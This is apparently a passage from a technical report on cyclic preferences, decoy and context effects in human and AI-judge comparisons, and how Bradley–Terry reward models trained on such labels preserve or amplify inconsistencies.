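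For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly at the limit. A second adviser who picked A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum would be 1.1, which is over the limit. If A is nearer than B 90% of the time and B is nearer than C 90% of the time, A must be nearer than C at least 80% of the time.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one broke them by more than chance could easily explain. That student chose d over e all 20 times and a over d 12 of 20 times. Someone with those rates who was choosing from a mix of rankings would pick a over e at least 60% of the time, but the student did so only 25% of the time.

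The researchers also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people. Four showed significant violations, about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of lotteries: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the inequalities significantly, both from the same student.

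Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences. They also object to forcing people to choose. Someone who is indifferent will pick each option about half the time, and in small samples, win rates near 50% often form cycles by chance. Rating tasks that don't allow ties have the same problem.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak, but showed that the triangle inequality can also miss them. Suppose someone's choices form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 66 of 100 sessions, and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Their win rates are 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 34% for A over C, almost the same as the first adviser's. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality, even though every session produced a cycle.

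A person can also fail the test even if their ranking never changes. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example of someone who always ranks A above B and B above C, but errs in 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, which are the same win rates as the second adviser's.

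Win rates alone therefore can't settle the question. A researcher also needs to know which choices a person makes together. Birnbaum's *true-and-error models*, which extend the error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic used for bets, work as follows:

1. The researcher presents every choice twice in each session, with other choices in between.
2. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within a session, though they may change between sessions. If someone answers the same question differently within a session, at least one answer is an error.
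3. If a choice has an error rate of e, the two answers differ 2e(1 − e) of the time. Differences on 18% of repeats therefore imply an error rate of 10%.
4. Three choices have eight possible patterns, of which two are cycles. The model estimates how often each pattern is the true one.

Having a person judge each of the three pairs twice helps distinguish a genuine cycle from random error. If each choice has a 10% chance of error, a person with a genuine cycle will show it both times in 53% of sessions (0.9⁶), while someone with a fixed ranking will show the same cycle twice in only about 0.7%.

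Birnbaum also found signs of changing preferences in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds of choices further apart in time tended to be less alike. This supports the idea that people change rankings, but it undermines the statistical test, which assumes that choices are independent.

Estimates from true-and-error models depend heavily on the options. In a 2007 experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez with lotteries like Tversky's, only about 1% of people had a genuine cycle among the three lotteries analysed. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna found many more in 2018 with a different design. In one set, each lottery had three equally likely prizes:

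| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Anyone who picks the option more likely to pay more in each pair will therefore choose in a cycle.

The experiment did produce cycles, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) reports that an average of 18% of people had the opposite cycle, and that the evidence was convincing for three of the eleven sets. In the set above, 26 of 100 people gave the opposite cycle both times, and nobody gave the predicted one twice.

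Between the two rounds, people had to rank the three lotteries. The number who gave the opposite cycle then fell from 59 to 39. True preferences in this set may therefore have changed between rounds, which would violate the model's assumption. Ranking several options may also make people's later choices more consistent.

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used the same design to study individuals. Each of 22 people faced every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences over time. This is the best evidence that some individuals have genuine cycles, because the analysis allows for both errors and changes of ranking.

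### How many people have cycles

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They compared transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances.

For the student whose choices appear above, the best version of their main model gives the lottery with the larger prize a lead of

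2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps between the lotteries)

The logistic function turns this lead into win rates of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for lotteries one, two, three and four steps apart. Under Bradley–Terry the leads would add up over successive steps, but here the lead shrinks with distance and then reverses, which produces the cycle.

The researchers compared the models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. Relative to a model with no restrictions, this student's data were about 1,400 times as probable under the weighing model but only a tenth as probable under a mix of rankings.

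The table shows the best-supported kind of model for each of the 116 participants. Tversky and another researcher had screened out 26 of them after a pretest, and no data were available for those 26.

| Best-supported description | People | Share of all 116 | Share of the 90 with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality | 26 | 22.4% | 28.9% |
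| Violates only weak stochastic transitivity | 15 | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Violates only the triangle inequality | 1 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Transitive | 44 | 37.9% | 48.9% |
| No restrictions | 4 | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| No data | 26 | 22.4% | – |

The 15 people in the second row could be switching between rankings, like the first adviser. The 26 in the first row are harder to explain. Errors pull win rates towards 50%. If three win rates in a cycle are all above 50% and add up to more than 200%, they would be even higher without errors, and further beyond what a mix of rankings allows. This argument applies when both tests fail on the same three lotteries, and it assumes that a pair's error rate doesn't depend on the person's ranking at the time.

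A more traditional analysis, based on how well each model fitted, gave lower figures. Models that violate weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for 34 of the 116 people (29.3%), and models that violate the triangle inequality did so for 18 (15.5%).

Cyclic choices were also fairly predictable. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest or another set of choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. In the Bayesian analysis, 20 of the 29 people they picked out did so (69.0%), compared with 5 of the 31 others with data, a larger difference than chance alone would produce.

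Tversky's semiorder did poorly here too. Among the 41 people who violated weak stochastic transitivity, the evidence favoured gradual weighing for 31 and a sharp threshold for 4, and was unclear for 6.

The results still varied a lot between studies. None of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students fall in the first row of the table, compared with 11 of 30 people in another replication. All five studies also used lotteries that Tversky had designed to produce cycles. A substantial minority of people can probably be led into cyclic choices, but these studies don't show how often raters make such choices when comparing ordinary chatbot answers. Birnbaum suspects that even the genuine cycles arose because Tversky's lotteries appeared as pie charts, in which two nearly equal slices can look identical.

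### How pooling raters produces cycles

If the adviser's three days were instead three raters with different rankings, the raters' majority preferences would form a cycle. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

The triangle inequality applies to groups as well. If every rater has a transitive ranking and makes no errors, the three win rates in a cycle can't add up to more than 200%, so if the rates are equal, none can exceed 67%. If each answer in a pooled cycle beats the next 70% of the time, at least some raters must have cyclic preferences or have made errors. Below the 200% limit, we can't tell from win rates whether the cycle comes from individuals or only from the group.

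### Cycles in human judgments of AI output

There is little direct evidence on how often human raters' comparisons of AI answers form cycles. Some of the best-known demonstrations of cyclic models used artificial data. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* created cycles by judging each pair of answers on a different quality.

*TASTE* (2026) measured majority cycles among designers who judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases per criterion. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1% of cases. The rates for all nine criteria were at or below that level, and four were significantly below it. Factions with opposing rankings should have pushed the rate above chance, so the researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual noise. This is evidence against widespread cycles in the group, but it doesn't measure cycles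 within individual designers, and people may judge designs differently from written answers.

Even a very large dataset may not show whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. People wrote most of the answers, and nearly all the preferences come from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Since each comment has a single score, these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever individual voters prefer.

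### Cycles in model judges

Researchers can cheaply ask AI judges about every pair, so they have measured cycles in AI judges much more often than in human raters. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model on answers from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

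A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge with a fixed ranking and no cyclic preferences could also produce the measured rates by making random errors. Errors on about 5% of comparisons would explain GPT-4o's rate, and errors on 14% and 19% would explain the rates of the other two judges in Jahan and colleagues' test. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that cycles are more common when the items are close in quality, which we would also expect if the cycles came from random errors.

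Counting cycles can also exaggerate how far a judge is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe preferences among 102 options that follow a perfect ranking except that the worst option beats the best, and that one exception creates 100 cycles.

AI judges may also switch between rankings, like the adviser. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several orderings. Suppose a model sometimes ranks three options A, B, C and sometimes B, C, A. Both rankings put B over C. If the model compares each pair once, it may also pick A over B under the first ranking and C over A under the second, which completes a cycle. With only two rankings, though, repeating each comparison many times would remove the cycle, because the majority choice for each pair would match the more common ranking.

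These rates can't substitute for human ones. A model judge may make more or fewer errors than a person, and nothing suggests that the two would form cycles over the same answers.

### The repeats a dataset would need

Neither these datasets nor MultiPref, HelpSteer3-Preference, PRISM and PluriHarms have enough repeated judgments from each rater to tell individual cycles from pooled ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) comes closer. Its model judges compare all 15 pairs among six answers to each question, in both orders. Twenty graduate students also judged a sample of 50 questions, and their judgments were far from perfectly consistent. But two judgments of a pair in opposite orders aren't enough to distinguish a random error from a habit of favouring the first answer.

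Even a properly repeated test can mislead if cycles are rare. Suppose raters err on 20% of comparisons, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests, and judge the same three pairs twice. A rater with a genuine cycle will show it both times 26% of the time, while a rater with a fixed ranking will show the same cycle twice 1.7% of the time. About 13% of the repeated cycles will then be genuine if 1% of raters have a genuine cycle, rising to about 77% if 18% of raters do.

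A developer could still estimate the overall share of raters with cycles from only 1,800 labels, with 300 raters making six judgments each. Identifying which raters have cycles would take many more sessions, as in Birnbaum's 2021 experiment. Raters are also more likely to recognise a distinctive chatbot answer than a lottery, and if they repeat their earlier choice from memory, an accidental cycle would look like a firm preference.

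## Whether the other options on offer change the choice

Most raters see only two answers at a time, but some datasets come from raters who ranked several at once, and a rater who sees a single pair has usually just judged other pairs. If those other answers affect the choice, the label used to train the reward model reflects them as well as the two answers being compared.

The standard reward model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so a third option can't change the odds between the first two. *Regularity*, a weaker condition, requires only that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. Regularity holds if people make random errors around fixed values, or if different people have different rankings, because in both cases a new option can only take choices away from the others. If an existing option gains choices, the new option must have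 changed how people judge the existing one.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

An *attraction effect* occurs when adding a clearly inferior option, called a decoy, makes a similar but better option more popular. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated it with products such as beer. One six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A typical decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was clearly worse than the first six-pack but not clearly worse than the second, which cost more.

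The researchers gave 153 business students choices like this in six product categories. In one case, 44% chose a car when it had one rival, and 66% chose it when there was also a decoy. The decoy raised the share of the option it resembled in 18 of 24 cases, and the average change across all 24 was about 9 percentage points. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the choices without the decoys. The favoured options received 56% of choices with the decoys and 53% without them. In 69 cases a student picked the favoured option only when the decoy was present, and in 40 only when it was absent, not counting cases where the student chose the decoy itself. If ordinary wavering accounts for 40 changes in each direction, the other 29, about 5% of choices, are due to the decoys. Huber and colleagues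 suspect that students repeated answers from memory, which would hide part of the effect.

The decoy may make people favor the $1.80 beer because they compare the beers pair by pair. The $1.80 beer beats the decoy outright, while the $2.60 beer is higher in quality but costs more. Or the decoy may stretch the range of quality, making a 20-point gap look smaller. The range can't be the whole explanation, since decoys of even lower quality had no greater effect.

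Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argues that people who can't decide pick the option that is easiest to justify, and that a decoy supplies a justification. In an experiment with 372 students, 31% chose a $1.90 beer over a better beer at $2.80. This rose to 43% with a decoy that resembled the cheaper beer and fell to 19% with one that resembled the more expensive beer. Switching decoys moved the cheaper beer's share by 33 points among students who expected to defend their choices in front of their class, compared with 16 points among students whose answers were confidential. This could matter for datasets that require raters to explain their choices, though writing a comment for a developer involves less pressure than facing a class.

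Simonson also predicted a *compromise effect*, in which an option gains support by being in the middle. In his clearest example, students chose between two calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. The students also saw a third battery that they couldn't choose.

| Unavailable battery | Chose 12 hours, 2% | Chose 14 hours, 4% |
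|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 0% | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% | 40% | 60% |

The same batteries were available each time, but the majority choice changed. Across five kinds of product, options gained an average of 17.5 points when they were in the middle.

A *similarity effect* occurs when a new option takes most of its choices from the options it resembles. In the earlier pet example, "feline" takes all its choices from "cat". This breaks IIA but not regularity, and nobody has changed their mind about cats and dogs. A copy that is about as good as the original splits the original's support, while a clearly worse copy can increase that support.

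The three effects call for different treatment. A similarity effect can arise from fixed preferences, so a developer should keep the preferences and change the model. Attraction and compromise effects look more like constructed preferences, since people seem to use the other options to settle a trade-off they are unsure about. Even then, the other options may provide information, since someone who knows little about batteries could reasonably guess a normal lifetime from the list.

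### When the attraction effect disappears

Huber's and Simonson's students saw little more than two numbers for each option. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies that mostly used more natural choices, such as drinks people could taste and apartments with a photograph of the view.

| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
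|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers, plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one quality shown, tasted or described without a number | 27 | 0 |

In one comparison, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy option, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as numbers, adding the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 34% to 35%. Almost nobody chose the decoy in either version, so people could evidently see that it was worse than the $33 bet.

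Some decoys even seemed to harm the option they resembled. When people could also taste a watery grape drink, the share choosing the normal grape drink over cherry fell from 53% to 39%, though this drop could be chance. With a decoy present, the share choosing one brand of bottled water fell from 70% to 52%, which is less likely to be chance.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 further attempts, of which only 11 produced a reliable effect. The effect was substantially smaller when the options were described in words or shown as pictures. Chance alone would produce two or three reliable effects in the predicted direction at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect is real but uncommon. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) points out that animals show it too, so it can't depend on presenting the options as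 numbers.

### Which kind of option a chatbot answer resembles

A chatbot answer is more like the natural options than like a row in a table, because raters have to read it to learn how clear or accurate it is. The closest comparison in Frederick and colleagues' work is a replication of an earlier experiment that had described products with both words and numbers. They found the attraction effect with the original materials, but not when they removed the numbers and kept the words.

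However, rating forms can reintroduce numbers, because developers often ask raters to score an answer's accuracy and clarity before giving an overall verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this to make judgments more careful. In an experiment with televisions, Frederick and colleagues used pictures to show people each set's image quality. The decoy, a set with a poor picture, had no significant effect when people rated the pictures after choosing. When they rated them first, it raised the share choosing a similarly priced set with a better picture from 34% to 41%. A similar experiment with bets found no decoy effect in either order, so greater susceptibility to decoys is only a possible side effect of such forms.

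Decoys may also be easier to spot among chatbot answers than among ordinary texts. A developer who samples four answers from one model will often get two that make the same points in the same order, but one adds a mistake. A rater can see at once which of those two is better, even if it is hard to compare either with an answer that is organised differently.

No published study seems to have tested for attraction or compromise effects in people's judgments of chatbot answers. The nearest is Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018), in which online workers ranked three documents by their relevance to a search topic. One document was relevant, one was irrelevant, and the third was either an unrelated text or a decoy that resembled the irrelevant document but matched the topic less well. Workers ranked the irrelevant document first 35% of the time when the third document was the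 decoy and 12% of the time when it was the unrelated text.

This large difference shows that context can affect judgments of text, but it may not be a pure attraction effect. Raters who saw two similar documents out of three could have inferred that the searcher wanted their shared theme. Eickhoff also selected the decoys with automatic measures of similarity and relevance, and did not test the original two documents without a third.

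Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for the same pattern in records of real searches. They identified 2,317 pairs in which one result, the decoy, resembled the other but was much less relevant. People were more likely to click on the better result than on a similar result with no decoy, and they rated it more useful. People who knew less about the topic rated it especially highly. Raters who judge answers outside their expertise might be similarly susceptible, but the researchers didn't assign the decoys at random, so something else about those results could explain the difference.

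A developer could test this directly by having some raters choose between answers A and B, and others choose among A, B and a damaged copy of B. Detecting a shift of 9 percentage points, the average in Huber's experiment, would take about 480 judgments from each group.

### Near-duplicate answers

Showing similarity effects in text requires no new experiment, because language has endless ways to say the same thing. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences for text must therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and ask how much this harms a reward model that assumes it.

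Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about the wording within a style. If raters choose among two answers in the popular style and one in the other, the two popular answers split the 60% and get 30% each, while the other answer gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares must score that answer ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than each of the others, so training favours the less popular style. If raters instead see one answer in each style, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the popular style scores 0.41 higher.

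The same error can occur when the mix of answers varies. With equal scores, the model expects a style to win in proportion to how many of the answers have it. If the style wins less often than that, training lowers its score. Suppose the chatbot already writes in the popular style 80% of the time. Among sets that contain both styles, the popular one then makes up this share of the answers on average:

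| Answers shown | Average share in the popular style |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |

With four answers, a style needs support from more than 66% of people to get the higher score, so a style with 60% support gets the lower one. The chatbot's tendency to write what people like makes the problem worse. With two answers, the threshold is 50%, because a pair that mixes styles always contains one of each. Xu and colleagues therefore consider the harm small when developers fit reward models to pairs, where two near-duplicates never appear together against a rival.

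One experiment tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, choosing an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs almost always gave the informative answer a higher score. A second model, trained on 800 sets of one short answer and three informative ones, usually preferred the short answer, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%. This happened because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the short one got 30%. The experiment used one question and no human raters, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often the error occurs in practice.

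Recording each choice as several pairs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 100 raters each pick the best of those four answers, and the developer records that the chosen answer beat the other three. Seventy raters pick an informative answer, which beats the one short answer each time, so the informative style gets 70 wins over the short style. The other 30 pick the short answer, which beats three informative answers each time, so the short style gets 90 wins over the informative style. The reward model still learns the wrong order. If the raters instead rank all four answers, and each puts every answer in their preferred style above every other, the informative style gets 210 wins to 90, which matches the 70 to 30 split among raters.

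Some training methods fail even with ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning trains a chatbot to reflect the variety of people's preferences by treating the probability of each answer as its score. If 60% of people prefer one style, the method makes each answer in that style 1.5 times as probable as each answer in the other. Suppose there are 10 possible answers in the popular style. Ignoring the drift penalty, the chatbot uses that style with probability

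15 / (15 + number of answers in the other style)

This is the intended 60% if the other style also has 10 answers, but 13% if it has 100. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one. They prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the chatbot to make each chosen answer more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. DPO, like ordinary reward modelling, avoids this problem as long as raters see only two answers at a time.

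A third answer can change how a reward model ranks two others, even when raters see only two answers at a time. In the colour experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, adding comparisons with green reversed the order of red and blue. The reversal came from combining the votes of people who disagreed.

### How context enters data that shows only pairs

When a dataset lists two answers and a winner, the rater may have seen more than two answers. Ranking k answers produces k(k − 1)/2 pairs (*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, 2025), so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Collecting pairs this way saves money, and full rankings avoid the vote-splitting error above. But the rater sees all the answers together, so a decoy could lift B above A, and the dataset would then record "B beats A" without recording that the decoy was present. A ranking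 also can't contain a cycle, so it hides any cyclic preferences the rater has.

Eickhoff's results on documents are the best evidence that rankings of text depend on what else is in the list. The order of the list also matters. In *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) found that people choosing the best of several answers strongly favoured those near the top, especially when there were more answers to read.

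Earlier items in a session can also affect later judgments. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed over 300,000 ratings of web pages from almost 600 workers for Microsoft's Bing search engine. If a worker's first rating in a session was "perfect", later ratings were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". The second rating was the most likely to match the first, and the influence faded after about ten ratings. Workers who are lenient throughout would produce some of the increase, but their leniency can't explain why it faded.

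The direction of this effect is hard to predict. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who began with twenty good documents rated later ones lower. Someone who rated texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) similarly noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed several very subjective ones. The layout of the task can also matter. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that labels of hate speech and offensive language changed when the task was split over two screens.

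All of this evidence concerns ratings of single items. A side-by-side comparison cancels any change in mood or standards that affects both answers equally, but not a change in what the rater looks for. After two pairs in which one answer contained a false date, a rater may check facts more carefully in the third. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers.

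Position on the screen has a measurable effect, though usually a small one. Thomas and colleagues had 1,000 untrained people compare two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a glaring green one that made the text hard to read. People chose the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. When experienced workers compared about 5,000 ordinary pairs, the left side had an advantage of only about 2%.

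Results for AI answers are mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. In the data used for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people picked the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, picked it more than 60% of the time. An even split could still hide raters who lean in opposite directions, so a better test is to show the same pair again in the other order. *PARIKSHA* (2024) did this for 10% of its comparisons of answers in several languages. People gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average, so position can't have affected them much.

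The system that supplied the rival answer could matter too, because raters judge each answer against its rival. A plain answer may seem clear next to a rambling one but thin next to a detailed one. A developer who draws most rivals from one chatty model might then overvalue brevity. There is no direct evidence of this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports departures from Luce's rule in Arena's votes, which show that the rival's identity can affect the odds. But shared errors about similar answers could produce these departures without any change in what people value.

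A difference in the quality of two answers can also be mistaken for an effect of their order. NVIDIA's researchers point out that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers in their dataset, so the apparent preference for the second position may partly have been a preference for better answers. Randomly assigning each system's answers to positions would separate the two. Seshadri and colleagues proved that comparisons of two options can't identify how each option affects the other's score, so it is harder to test whether the competing answer changes what raters value.

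### Context effects in model judges

AI judges respond to context too, but not always as people do. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, though the size of the effects depended on the decoy. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a newer model that matched short messages to labels. Adding a paraphrase of a wrong label drew support away from that label, which is a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect.

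Similarly, a judge model's verdict on one written rule can change when it checks other rules at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a chatbot's answer broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a longer list that included it. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules together. Almost all the inconsistencies were in this lenient direction, and every model tested had more of them with longer lists. This may be closer to overlooking something than to an attraction effect, because the other rules aren't rival options. Further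 training of the judge and clearer rules helped, but asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

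## Whether training removes, keeps or enlarges the inconsistency

A reward model has to give each answer one score even when the labels contradict each other. Fitting the scores averages out independent errors but keeps any bias that raters share, and training a chatbot on the scores can turn a slight bias into a strong one. If the raters' preferences form a cycle, fitting still ranks the answers, but which answer ranks first may depend only on how often the developer asked about each pair.

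### What the fitted scores preserve

During training, each comparison pushes two scores in opposite directions. Let P be the chance of winning that the model currently gives an answer. If the answer wins, the logistic loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − P. If it loses, the loss pushes its score down in proportion to P. The scores settle when the pushes on every answer cancel, which for answer A means

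sum of (1 − P) over A's wins = sum of P over A's losses

Moving all the P terms to one side gives

number of A's wins = sum of P over all of A's comparisons

At the optimum, then, each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins.

If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the scores must rank the answers by total wins, which is the Borda count. When A's score is higher than B's, the model predicts that A wins most of their direct comparisons and does better than B against every other answer. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its observed total. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this ranking result for unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

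A total doesn't record which option beat which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head, as happened with blue in the colour experiment.

The same paper notes that chatbot answers, unlike candidates in an election, are vastly numerous and resemble one another. Most answers in a dataset appear in only a few comparisons, so the model has to learn from what they have in common. If the score is a weighted sum of features, a similar balance applies to each feature. The winners that the fitted model predicts have as much of it, on average, as the winners that raters picked. For example, if length is a feature and raters' picks are on average 20 words longer than the rejected answers, the model's predicted picks are also 20 words longer on average, whether raters value the extra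 words or are fooled by them.

### How a cycle becomes a ranking

If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, then with 100 comparisons of each pair, every answer wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair, even though the raters' preferences still form a cycle.

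Now suppose the developer asks about A and B 200 times and about the other pairs 100 times each. A wins 140 + 30 = 170 of its 300 comparisons, B wins 60 + 70 = 130 of 300, and C still wins 100 of 200. By symmetry, C's score is 0 and the other two are x and −x, where

200σ(2x) + 100σ(x) = 170

The solution is x = 0.16, so A scores 0.16, C scores 0 and B scores −0.16. This ranking matches the raters' preference for A over B but reverses their other two preferences, since 70% preferred C to A and 70% preferred B to C. If the developer had instead doubled the questions about B and C, B would rank first, and if they had doubled the questions about C and A, C would.

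These gaps are small, but optimisation magnifies their effect. If the chatbot starts out giving the three answers equally often and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, training would lead it to give A 81% of the time, C 16% and B 3%, even though the raters would still prefer C to A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the schedule matters. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average mismatch between the raters' win rates and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If one set of scores can match every win rate, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weighting makes the fit more accurate on common pairs and less accurate on rare ones. Some mismatch is likely because the model has so few scores to adjust. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026)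 notes that n answers have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates but only n − 1 free scores, so ten answers have 45 win rates and 9 free scores.

A good fit doesn't show that raters are consistent, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model always fits if the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer could take every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one without asking any raters, and a single score would still fit the data perfectly.

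### Mixing two ways of asking

In the betting experiments with an added cash option, people chose the safer bet 74% of the time but put a higher price on it only 34% of the time. Suppose a developer converts the prices into comparisons and mixes them with the choices. If a share s of the labels comes from prices, the safer bet's win rate is

0.74(1 − s) + 0.34s = 0.74 − 0.4s

The safer bet scores higher until 60% of the labels come from prices, and lower after that. The last column of the table assumes β = 0.1 and a chatbot that initially recommends the two bets equally often.

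| Labels from prices | Safer bet's win rate | Safer bet's score lead | How often the trained chatbot recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 100% | 34% | −0.66 | 0.1% |

Raising the share of the data that comes from prices from half to three quarters takes the chatbot from usually recommending the safer bet to rarely recommending it, even though what people want hasn't changed. The mixed data doesn't reveal the problem, because a win rate of 54% could equally come from people disagreeing about a single question.

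Developers do mix questions this way. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. They then had the models score answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and checked whether the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one.

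| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The 25.1% is an unintended compromise that depends partly on how many labels of each kind the dataset contains. Distributional preference learning did better when the researchers judged answers by the low end of their predicted range of scores, favouring the harmful answer on 13.4% of prompts with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

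### When errors average out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted scores still rank the answers by average value if a rater's errors are independent from one answer to the next and all follow the same ordinary distribution. Thurstone's model with equal spreads meets this condition, and so do Gumbel errors.

The condition can fail when some answers provoke stronger reactions than others. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from feedback that comes mostly from high-income students. If mentioning a grant for low-income students is worth 10 points to the 20% who could use it and −1 point to everyone else, the mention is worth 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that leaves it out. The fit depends on how often an answer wins, not on how strongly raters feel about it. The same thing can happen with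 one rater whose reactions are usually mild and occasionally strong.

A bias that raters share also violates the condition, because their errors then depend on the answer's features. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that standard agreement checks don't remove this bias.

### An experiment with swapped labels

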